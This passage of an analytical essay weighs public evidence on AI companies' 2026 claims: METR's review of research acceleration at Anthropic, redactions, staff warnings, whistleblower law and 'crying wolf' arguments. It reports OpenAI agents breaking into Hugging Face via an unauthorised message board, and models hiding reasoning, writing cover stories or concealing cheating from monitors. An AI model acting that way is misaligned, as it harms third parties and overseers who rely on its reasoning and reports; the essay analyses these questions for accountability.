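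People at Anthropic told METR that AI was mainly helping researchers and rarely contributing entirely on its own, though METR saw signs that this might soon change. The interpretation that AI caused most of the acceleration is partly confirmed. It is the judgment of outsiders who read the records, but some of them disagreed with each other, and nobody else can review their reasoning in full.

METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop progress from continuing over the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data, ideas or computing power. It found no evidence of serious ones, but wasn't confident because its view had changed several times as it got more information. thezvi went much further, writing that by naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement is less than a year away. One year of faster benchmark scores is weak evidence for that, particularly when AI was mostly assisting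 people. The forecast of still faster progress hasn't been settled yet, but should be by late 2027.

In an update of 20 November, METR described models' usefulness for AI research as improving rapidly and increasingly hard to measure, according to the summary on *研究*, the Chinese version of its research page.

### Why METR gave the staff polls little weight

Anthropic's employees had reported a far bigger effect. In informal Slack polls, those using the company's best internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The average had been about half that a few months earlier, with Mythos 5.

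METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Infobae reports two of METR's reasons, that people had put little effort into their answers and that one person's improvement is not the same as the company's. To illustrate the second, suppose a researcher spends half her time writing code and half deciding what to try and waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes only the coding 12 times as fast, a job that took 10 hours takes 5 hours and 25 minutes, so she works about 1.8 times as fast overall. Her overall speed could at most double, even if coding took no time.

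People also do different work when a tool makes it faster. An engineer might use AI to build a neat chart in one hour that would have taken her 12 by hand. She can truthfully report a twelvefold gain on the chart, but she wouldn't have made it without AI, and it may be worth very little to the company. METR had written about this in May 2026, distinguishing gains on old tasks, gains on new tasks and gains in the value of the work. In a survey of 349 technical workers published the same month, METR found a median self-reported gain in value of 1.4 to 2 times, and it gave reasons to doubt even that.

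Self-reports can be wrong about the direction of an effect as well as its size. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) covers a trial in which experienced programmers did some tasks with AI tools and others without. They took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them faster. The early-2025 tools are long out of date, so the 19% is weak evidence about Claude today. But the programmers' mistake about their own speed is still a good reason to distrust a Slack poll.

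METR's scepticism about the November staff survey, whose answers pointed towards danger, is more convincing because it had earlier rejected a similar survey that the company was using to reassure people. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report rated the risk from automated research as low and cited a staff survey. In a review that May, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the survey was little evidence about the risk because of its sample size, the wording and framing of its questions, and people's general difficulty in answering such questions accurately.

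### What Anthropic had said in August

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed of that work, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Insiders usually claim instead that what they have seen is bigger than the public thinks. Outsiders couldn't check Anthropic's claim. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence because its models had become too capable for its best tests of research tasks.

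METR read the public version of the report, a private version and other internal data. According to KSL, it concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR could not describe its more detailed estimates because of Anthropic's redactions.

The two statements look like a flat contradiction, but the figures in circulation measure different things:

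| Source | What it compares | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report, August | Research with AI and without it | Significant, but below 2 |
| Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 | Benchmark progress now and before, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 |
| METR, November | Benchmark progress now and before, with those models | 1.9 |
| METR's overall judgement | Progress on well-specified tasks, now and before | about 2 |
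| Staff polls, October | One person's work with AI and without it | about 12 |

Anthropic's "below 2" could have been right by its own measure, and METR's published numbers don't rule it out. By METR's estimates for October, the company was moving at twice its old pace and would have moved at about 1.2 times the old pace without the extra AI, so AI was making it about 1.7 times as fast. That is a low estimate, because the old pace already included some help from AI. Research may also have sped up more than results did, if each improvement was harder to find than the last.

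But METR's complaint was about the whole report, which could have given too mild a picture even if its sentence about a factor of 2 was accurate. METR had no obvious motive to embarrass a company whose cooperation it needed. It is still unclear whether the August statement was accurate, because readers have seen neither the private version nor the data behind it, both of which Anthropic holds.

Some people had come close to METR's answer without access. In July Kwa, a METR researcher, used figures published by Anthropic to argue that the gain to its researchers was plausibly above 2, but said that others at METR disagreed. thezvi was unimpressed by the surprise at the November report, since people inside the companies had long been "shouting from the rooftops" about what they knew. He has a point, but they would have been just as vocal if they had been wrong. Anthropic's staff were also reporting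 a factor of 12.

### What Anthropic removed from the report

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Their agreement let Anthropic remove anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted parts. METR said they did, and added a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

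These rights matter because they let METR's readers know roughly what kind of material was removed, while readers of company reports seldom know that anything is missing. METR's readers also know that an outsider who saw the removed material stands by the published conclusions, which Anthropic had no power to change.

Readers can't judge the removed material for themselves. METR acknowledged that the report does not achieve transparency about the evidence and that the public must rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal. Much of the removed material had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to fit it together. This ambiguity makes the dependence on one evaluator more serious, because a second team reading the same evidence might honestly have reached a different figure, such as 1.4 or 2.5.

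McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that details of what was driving the speed-up are "commercially sensitive" and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would make the dangers worse. Both reasons are plausible, but they don't explain why only one outside organisation should read the evidence. thezvi, who wanted fewer redactions but preferred this report to none, passed on the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and proposed that Congress ask for the full text.

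Anthropic also removed the analysis of several bottlenecks, so the public has METR's statement that it found no serious ones without the reasoning behind it. That reasoning would have been particularly useful because METR had changed its mind about the bottlenecks more than once.

METR's earlier reviews had given readers more assurance about withheld evidence. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR saw Anthropic's drafts both with and without redactions, so it knew what the company was leaving out. In the spring of 2026, METR assessed the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* opens with a statement that, except where noted, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* gave readers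 only partial assurance. Anthropic's February report relied heavily on non-public evidence. METR had seen some of this evidence through other projects, but it did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

On 5 November McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks". It would include where the company stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties its safety measures to what its models can do. METR's Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic had already passed the point the policy calls "dramatic acceleration". A company analysis can explain how Anthropic interprets its data, but it would help outsiders check METR's work only if it restored some of what the company had cut.

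### How far METR depends on the companies

METR's need for access is a better reason for doubt than money. METR's *Featured Research* states that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments but has received access and tokens (the units in which developers meter use of their models) from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. An evaluator that studies unreleased models can't do its job if companies stop inviting it, so it has some reason to avoid offending them. Companies also choose whom to invite and when, so one that expected a damaging result could choose not to invite an evaluator.

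METR's record is reassuring on the first point. In May, METR said that Anthropic's February report did not support its conclusion, and three months later Anthropic gave METR access to its records. In November, METR publicly contradicted the tone of the August report. McCandlish said that METR had formed its conclusions completely independently, and that many of them matched his own. His agreement adds little because he and METR were looking at the same data, but nothing in the public record contradicts his claim that METR was independent.

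It is less clear which result would have suited Anthropic. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month, in what might be the largest offering ever, and investors might like to hear that its progress had doubled. But the finding was also awkward, because the company had rated the risk as low in August and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to slow down in his September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". Since Anthropic had reasons to want either result, its motives don't help much in judging whether anyone skewed the finding.

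METR's own expectations are more informative. Its team had thought a clear acceleration would be surprising, because improvements tend to get harder to find and progress depends heavily on computing power. By thezvi's account, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Most of the evaluators came to believe in a doubling despite expecting little, so it is less likely that they saw a large effect in ambiguous records because they expected one.

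Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, could also have requested an external review of the August risk report, but it had not done so when thezvi discussed the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

Anthropic has since pledged to embed third-party evaluators in the company. McCandlish said METR's assessment began well before that pledge and is separate from it, but illustrates why embedding evaluators is a good idea. Evaluators who work inside a company for months can notice things a visitor wouldn't know to ask about, and can see a decision being made instead of reading about it later. They may also come to depend more on the people around them. Embedding doesn't by itself settle what evaluators may publish, and in METR's case publishing restrictions limited what readers could learn far more than any lack of access did.

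### OpenAI's agents and the attack on Hugging Face

Outsiders can also check what a company says about its own failures, which it has an obvious motive to play down. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In August OpenAI published an account of the incident, and METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, published their findings. Two METR employees and one Redwood employee working for METR had examined how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. METR summarises the incident as a break-in lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised shared message board.

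This was easier than measuring the pace of research. An intrusion leaves traces on the victim's computers as well as the attacker's, so OpenAI could not have left out much of the attack without risking contradiction by Hugging Face. But the agents' earlier messages to each other were in OpenAI's own records, so an outside reader is the only protection against the company selecting flattering ones. METR describes the investigation as brief and lists it as a partnership, so it too relied on the company's cooperation.

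The claim that the agents coordinated the break-in is confirmed. Their reasons are harder to establish, even with access to every message, because a model's written reasoning may not fully or accurately record what produced its behaviour. Someone could test an explanation by changing the agents' instructions or surroundings and rerunning them in a sealed copy of the network.

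## Staff warnings that are still unresolved

METR could read Anthropic's records because the company invited it to. Employees see many of the same records but can seldom show them to anyone. Several groups of current and former staff have therefore issued warnings that outsiders can check only in part.

### The Right to Warn letter of 2024

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of whom signed anonymously, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They described dangers ranging from deeper inequality to a loss of control over AI systems that could end in human extinction, and noted that the companies had acknowledged these dangers.

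The signatories' main claim was that AI companies had substantial non-public information about what their systems could do, how well their safeguards worked and how likely different harms were. They wrote that the companies had only weak obligations to share some of it with governments, and none to share it with civil society. They didn't trust all the companies to share it voluntarily.

The signatories said that the evidence existed but not what it showed, which is unusual for an appeal to unseen evidence. Its existence is confirmed, and the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report in 2026 is exactly the kind they meant. But the signatories didn't say whether the information hidden in 2024 made extinction look more likely, so nobody can check that.

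The part about legal obligations was based on public law and is now partly out of date. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to report critical safety incidents to the state and to send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The state can keep these documents confidential, so the complaint about civil society still largely holds for unreleased models.

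One signatory, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, made a separate claim that was specific enough to check. He told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested a version of its Bing search engine in India with an early form of GPT-4, and that he had heard it did so without approval from the safety panel it ran with OpenAI. Microsoft denied using the model, but after the article appeared, it looked again and confirmed both the tests and the missing review.

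### How OpenAI tied equity to silence

The signatories also complained that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". The best evidence for this had come out a few weeks earlier, when the journalist Kelsey Piper reported OpenAI's exit terms in Vox.

OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity that vested, or became theirs, over time. When they left, the company asked them to sign an agreement never to criticise it or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose equity that had already vested. Because OpenAI was a private company, former staff could usually sell their equity only in sales that it arranged, and it could exclude them from those too.

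Kokotajlo refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. He had said it was about 85% of his family's wealth. After the press coverage, OpenAI promised not to cancel anyone's vested equity and released most former staff from the ban on criticism. Altman said he hadn't known about the threat to vested equity. Vox then published company documents that contained the threat and bore Altman's signature, though this doesn't prove that he had read them closely.

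The documents and OpenAI's own retreat therefore confirm the claim about the exit terms. Kokotajlo's refusal was a strong costly signal, because the strength of such a signal depends on the financial loss he expected when he made the choice. But he accepted that loss to be free to speak in general, not to back any particular claim about OpenAI's models.

The terms also change how to interpret the years before May 2024, when few former OpenAI employees criticised the company publicly. If many of them would have lost a large amount of money by speaking, their silence gave outsiders almost no reason to feel reassured.

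### Which laws protect staff who speak

Ordinary American whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law. This was little use to the signatories, as Sayidali and colleagues point out, because the risks they feared weren't illegal. Lawmakers have since filled some of the gap:

| Measure | Status | What staff can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law itself | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or certain people inside the company |
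| European Union whistleblower directive, as applied to the AI Act | Applies since August 2026 | Breaches of the AI Act | The employer or the authorities, and the public in limited cases |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Bill, still pending in November 2026 | Security vulnerabilities, breaches of federal law, or failure to respond to a specific danger to the public | Federal officials, Congress or the employer |

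The California protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so a researcher who trains models and comes across something alarming may not be covered. "Catastrophic" means, roughly, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

The federal bill is broader because it would cover all current and former employees and contractors of AI companies. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In the meantime, existing securities law helps a little by protecting employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud on shareholders. It has covered Anthropic's staff since the company went public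 in November.

The signatories had also asked companies not to punish staff who publish confidential information about risks after every other channel has failed. The European directive comes closest to this, because it can protect someone who goes public after the authorities have failed to act, or when the danger is imminent. Under the American measures, evidence goes mostly to officials, who can check it, but the public still has only the employee's word unless those officials publish what they find.

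Legal protection is also hard to use. Sayidali and colleagues describe a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Neither outsiders nor employees considering whether to speak can tell which account is right.

### "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026

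By the summer of 2026, warnings were coming from more than a few dissidents. On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". A copy of that day's list in akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*, shows 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. A day later there were more than 1,200, including senior executives, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

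In an open letter, employees of frontier AI labs warned about AI systems that automate AI research. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes their view that there is "a real risk" of development accelerating beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They argued that no company or country could easily slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a coordinated slowdown, but did not ask for a slowdown to begin.

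Most of this rests on general arguments about competition and on the public fact that no such tools exist. Only the judgement about acceleration could be based on unseen evidence, and METR's later finding supports it for Anthropic. The public also had some of the same reasons for concern, because OpenAI had disclosed the week before that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

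The signatories share workplaces and news, so their judgements are far from independent, but their number partly eases the worry that the public hears only from the most alarmed employee. Such wide agreement required vague wording. Someone who puts the chance of losing control at 2% and someone who puts it at 50% could both sign a sentence about "a real risk". No later event could show that either was wrong to sign, so the warning as worded cannot be tested.

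### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted a far blunter warning on X. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). He said both were racing towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) that could improve itself.

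In his most quoted sentence, he wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. He was describing his colleagues' beliefs rather than anything he had seen a model do. His unseen evidence is private conversations. He added in the same thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* printed in Turkish, that many executives and senior researchers voice their fears in private but choose their words carefully for the press.

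Coxon's colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that he himself put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at over 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. His reply partly confirms the claim that people building AI hold this fear. It's certainly true of some, but nobody has shown how many.

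Hubinger's deadline was also looser than Coxon's. If he spread a 10% risk evenly over ten years, only about 4 percentage points would fall before the end of 2030. His figure is a personal estimate that no test result could produce. Coxon's forecast can't be proved wrong either, because Coxon said only what "could" happen, as OpenAI did in its warning about GPT-2.

Coxon was more measured the next day, when he told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners later. So "neither company is acting responsibly" was his judgement on taking part in the race at all, rather than a report of misconduct, and a reader can assess it from public facts.

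He also said it was "just a daily fact" that models know when people are testing them. This is confirmed. A year earlier, Anthropic had reported in its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model sometimes said it thought it was being tested. Outsiders can look for the same behaviour in models on sale.

Coxon said he left after four months, two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Anthropic could easily have contradicted the dates. He also said he was leaving the industry, which rules out a better-paid job at a competitor. He kept his equity in OpenAI, but it would probably lose value if people acted on his warning. These facts make his sincerity hard to doubt, though the size of his loss isn't public.

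### Amodei's essay

Four days after Coxon resigned, Anthropic's chief executive published his own call for restraint, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically fast "since roughly this summer", and that over the last few months he had become convinced the industry must improve its models more slowly. He proposed outside evaluators embedded in the companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries.

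The statement about pace was based on internal data that few people could have known better. It is partly confirmed, because METR found a clear acceleration in Anthropic's records but could not see other companies' progress in the same detail. The rest of the essay's argument, that commercial racing makes risks worse and that safety work needs time to catch up, is general and does not depend on secret evidence.

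A month earlier, Anthropic had published the risk report that METR later found had understated the acceleration. Readers in September therefore had both a mild and an urgent description of the company's progress. The two may not conflict, since "drastically fast" doesn't specify a rate. But the difference suggests how much wording can vary when the audience can't see the data.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei about the danger of a commercial race but pointed out that Anthropic was winning it. The company was preparing to sell shares and had told investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. If all companies slowed down, Anthropic might keep its lead. This is a good reason not to let Anthropic write the rules, but a weaker reason to doubt the claim about pace, which METR was able to check against the records.

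In November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and argued that the size of the risks depends on the choices developers and societies make. He wrote that the right choices could make the risks very small. thezvi complained in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserted this more than he argued for it. Hubinger, with access to much of the same evidence, had said that Anthropic wasn't clearly on track to solve the problem. The two statements are compatible, since Amodei was describing what is possible and Hubinger what Anthropic has achieved, but they leave very different impressions.

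Amodei has also made at least one forecast with a deadline. According to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*, he warned that a "swarm" of AI-driven malicious programs could take over the internet in less than a year. That forecast is still open, but because he said "could", a year without such a takeover wouldn't refute it.

### The Axios report of 24 November

The latest warning depends more on unseen evidence than any of the others. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees no longer believe the companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. It cited more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The headline on the page went further, calling the models "too powerful to ever release", but the article says that some insiders think the problem is fixable.

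Its main statements have very different amounts of public support:

| What the sources said | Public corroboration | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones | The mathematical proofs, and for Anthropic the scores METR saw | Partly confirmed |
| The models are difficult, if not impossible, to contain in internal tests | The attack on Hugging Face | Partly confirmed: "difficult" holds, "impossible" is open |
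| The most advanced models hide their reasoning or write cover stories | Experiments on much older models | Open |
| Many employees doubt that the models can be released safely | General warnings by named staff, none about a particular model | Open |
| People in the companies are debating whether to stop releasing or training new models | Public calls by both chief executives to pace development | Partly confirmed |
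| Executives may choose profits over safety (a fear of some staff) | None, and Coxon had not seen it happen at Anthropic | Open |

The statement about hidden reasoning matters most for safety. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text, usually with the help of another model, to look for signs of cheating. This works only if the text reflects what the model is doing.

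Published research makes the sources' account plausible. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers described training a model while penalising it for writing in its reasoning that it intended to cheat. The model learned to leave out the intention but often still cheated. That same spring, Anthropic published an experiment in which researchers added hints to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint to reach its answer, it mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time. Both companies have replaced those models several times since, so these results can't confirm what the newest ones do.

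"More than two dozen" is a large number of sources for a news story, and much better than the two behind the story of the Q* letter. But it is weak evidence of how many employees agree. If the two companies together had 8,000 staff and 2% of them held this view, that would be 160 people, more than enough to supply two dozen sources. In addition, some of the people quoted on the debates worked outside the companies.

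Neither company denied the report in the replies that Mills printed. An OpenAI spokesperson said that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The spokesperson added that the company was willing to lose money by delaying or withholding models, and had already put off pretraining a recent one to improve security. These replies support the claim that the companies take the problem seriously, but neither company addressed the alleged cover stories. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that the report also included no response from executives to the charge about profits.

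Anthropic's reply usefully corrects the story's framing of the danger. A model that can break out of a test environment can do so before any customer has used it, as the Hugging Face attack showed. Keeping the strongest models inside the companies, as some of the sources favoured, would also leave outsiders with even less to check.

### What would settle the open claims

An outside evaluator could test for cover stories in a few weeks. It could give an internal model 200 hard problems, leave an answer file that the model could find but wasn't allowed to open, and check the computer's logs to see whether the model opened it. Suppose the model opened the file in 60 runs and disclosed this in its written reasoning in 45 of them. It would have concealed the cheating in the other 15, a quarter of the cases. The evaluator would then read those 15 to see whether the model gave a false explanation,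 which would be a cover story, or just didn't mention the file. Running an older model on the same problems would show whether concealment was getting worse. If the newest model disclosed its cheating just as often as the older one and never invented an explanation, that would be strong evidence against the sources' claims.

Containment needs a similar test, with a fixed number of attempts in a sealed copy of the company's network. An anonymous survey could measure staff opinion if it named the model and safeguards in question and most employees answered. Such a survey is good evidence of what employees believe, unlike the polls in which they estimated their own productivity. A release that went ahead over a written objection from the people responsible for safety would be decisive evidence for the charge about profits, while a cancelled release would count against it.

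Most developments since 24 November have been political. Representative Greg Casar said the public deserved to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz called waiting until next year to act "absolutely indefensible", IBTimes UK reports. The AI commentator Andrew Curran wrote that attitudes among people he knew at the companies had started to change in June. That fits the date in Amodei's essay, but it also rests on private knowledge.

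Casar's party, the Democrats, won both houses of Congress in November, and its incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). From January, they can subpoena both the test logs and the people who read them. The logs would be more useful, because an employee can testify about a cover story he saw but may not know how many runs contained none.

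## What can be inferred from so few episodes

Outsiders can't yet check the Axios report, so many will judge it by how earlier claims turned out. Some conclude from that history that AI companies have been raising false alarms since GPT-2 and should be ignored. Others think the warnings are meant to sell the product or shape the law. Still others think insiders have been proved right and deserve to be believed.

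### Whether the laboratories have cried wolf

The phrase "cry wolf" comes from Aesop's fable of a shepherd boy who raises false alarms until the villagers ignore a true one. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, applied it to Jacob Coxon's resignation. He listed earlier warnings about lost jobs, unimaginable risks and loss of control, and wrote that none of them had come true. He also listed some failed promises, including Bill Gates's 2004 forecast that spam would be gone within two years.

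The argument holds only if the same people are making the same kind of claim on the same kind of evidence. Gates's forecast meets none of these conditions. It may be a reason to distrust confident executives, but it has little bearing on Coxon, who was about 20 when OpenAI announced GPT-2.

Marcus makes a better case in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*. He points out that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark all worked on the GPT-2 announcement before they co-founded Anthropic, and he accuses them of repeating one routine, "Scare, hype, release," for seven years.

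The two cases are similar, but two cases seven years apart are weak evidence of a routine. According to The Decoder, the industry mostly tested models, added safeguards and released them instead in the years between. LaMDA and Q* don't count as further cases, because the company itself didn't issue a warning in either one.

In 2019 OpenAI's evidence was samples of text and a list of imagined misuses, whereas in 2026 Anthropic could point to repaired flaws in widely used software, and a government institute tested its model, Mythos, within weeks. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* reported that security experts agreed the model's abilities mattered, though some doubted the most alarming claims.

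A false alarm about one model is evidence about the people who raised it. Clark concluded that forecasters like him had a poor record on timing and scale, so a listener has good reason to discount the next forecast of misuse from the same group. The false alarm is much weaker evidence about a stronger model. GPT-2 did little harm partly because it needed so much human supervision, a limitation that may not apply to stronger models. Some of what OpenAI feared in 2019 later came true of GPT-2's successors.

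Even an honest and well-informed person will raise many false alarms if she warns about unlikely disasters. Suppose a researcher speaks up whenever she correctly estimates a 5% chance of serious harm. There is an 86% chance (0.95³) that her first three warnings will all be false alarms. For someone who warns about imaginary dangers, the chance is 100%. Three false alarms therefore raise the odds that a researcher is warning about imaginary dangers by a factor of only about 1.2 (1/0.86).

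The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar point in November 2026, after METR's report had led several researchers to shorten their forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo's baseline scenario now had AI improving itself explosively in 2027, and Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, saw a "material risk" of an AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz expected critics to call such people discredited if 2027 passed quietly. In the 2016 election, the forecaster Nate Silver had given Donald Trump a real chance while others gave him almost none. Mowshowitz thought the AI forecasters should lose about as much credibility as Silver would have lost if Hillary Clinton had won. Using round figures of 30% for Silver and 1% for his rivals, a Clinton victory would have favoured the rivals by a factor of about 1.4 (0.99/0.70).

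This defence works best for people who gave a probability beforehand. OpenAI gave none in 2019, and "material risk" isn't a number. The defence also weakens as failed warnings accumulate. If the researcher's 5% estimates were accurate, there would be less than a 5% chance of 60 warnings in a row failing to come true, so after that many her listeners would be right to doubt her.

### Danger as advertising

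In October 2026, Scott Alexander set out to refute this argument on his blog Astral Codex Ten, and he distinguished several versions of it. In one, a system that could kill everyone must be clever enough to run an office. In another, talk of extinction crowds out complaints about plagiarism and water use. In the most popular, companies want rules so strict that only a few well-connected firms may build AI.

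Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, states the advertising version well. He accepts that the risks may be real. But he argues that companies that have spent enormous sums need customers and investors to believe the technology is extraordinarily powerful, and that calling it an "extinction-level technology" makes it sound as powerful as possible. He thinks a warning helps to sell AI, "intentional or not", so showing that the speaker was sincere does not rebut his argument.

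Other industries have usually played down their risks. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* observes that even nuclear power companies always did so. Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) argues that AI companies volunteer frightening stories because no advertisement could work as well. Its example is a story about GPT-4 that OpenAI published in the model's system card without mentioning the human prompts and interventions. The omission is a fault whatever OpenAI's motive was, because readers couldn't tell how much of the behaviour was the model's own.

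Marcus also cites the order of events in his complaint about Mythos. Anthropic withheld the model in April, its valuation jumped, and two months later it added some guardrails and began selling a model of the same class. He noted that companies had just begun to limit their AI spending. But the sale was consistent with Anthropic's April plan, which The Decoder reported was to try out its safeguards on a less risky Claude Opus model first. The jump in valuation is poor evidence of motive too, because investors would also pay more for a company whose model really could find thousands of flaws.

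The regulatory version became popular within days of Coxon's resignation. *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) reports that a researcher, Parker Thayer, found that accounts of people worried about extinction had spread Coxon's posts in the crucial first minutes. Thayer connected those accounts to charitable funders backed by Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who also hold shares in Anthropic. Elon Musk called the affair a "psy op".

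Those links are relevant, but friends and allies would also have shared a post they agreed with. The critics have interests of their own. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) describes more than 10,000 posts attacking people who warn about AI. Johnston traced much of the activity to accounts tied to the White House, the AI industry and its political groups. He searched for accounts already pushing this message, so his figures can't show what share of all criticism is organised, and he found some active critics with no known ties to the industry. Musk owns an AI company, and by late September he too had endorsed finding ways to pace development.

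People who suspect the companies of a plot disagree about its aim. Ough's critics say that fear produces regulation, which protects the largest firms. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute published an article arguing that the same fear prevents regulation. If strict laws and no laws would both count as confirmation, the general suspicion can't be disproved.

Zeteo's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* reports that Anthropic's draft bill would let regulators block a model if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Zeteo finds these thresholds scandalously high. Anyone can read a bill this specific and work out which companies would bear the costs and which would escape them, without knowing what Dario Amodei privately believes.

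Alexander's reply is strongest against the idea that companies invented the danger as advertising. He cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Two of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, now campaign on the danger, though Hinton is an imperfect example of an unaffiliated expert because he worked at Google until 2023. The third, Yann LeCun, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried, which is the opposite of what the advertising theory would predict.

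The company leaders also held these views before they had companies to promote. Amodei took part in a long written debate about superintelligence in 2013, when he didn't work in technology. Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat" to humanity's existence ten months before he started OpenAI, and Musk made similar statements in 2014.

This is good evidence that the fear is sincere, but it doesn't show that any particular claim is true. Academics who answered a survey in 2024 gave their opinion of AI in general, so they can't vouch for what an unreleased model did in a test two years later. A person can also sincerely fear extinction and still exaggerate a test result, or time its publication to suit a sale of shares.

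A general warning is less informative when it comes from someone with long-held fears. Someone who has worried about AI since 2013 would probably still be warning about it in 2026, whatever the latest model had done. If he would do so 95% of the time after alarming internal results and 85% of the time after dull ones, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.1. Listeners learn more from a new and specific claim, as when Amodei wrote that progress had quickened since the summer.

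The objections that have held up best don't depend on the company's motives. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, points to the browser defences missing from Anthropic's Firefox test. He also thought that a gain of 16 percentage points on one measure looked like steady progress rather than a frightening leap. That is debatable. If he meant CyberGym, a test of reproducing known flaws, The Decoder reports that the score rose from 66.6% to 83.1%, which cut the share of failures by about half. But readers can settle a disagreement like this by looking at the numbers. Schneier on Security asked for independent audits and compulsory disclosure of aggregate results, which would help whether or not a company's warnings are advertising.

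### Whether insiders have been proved right

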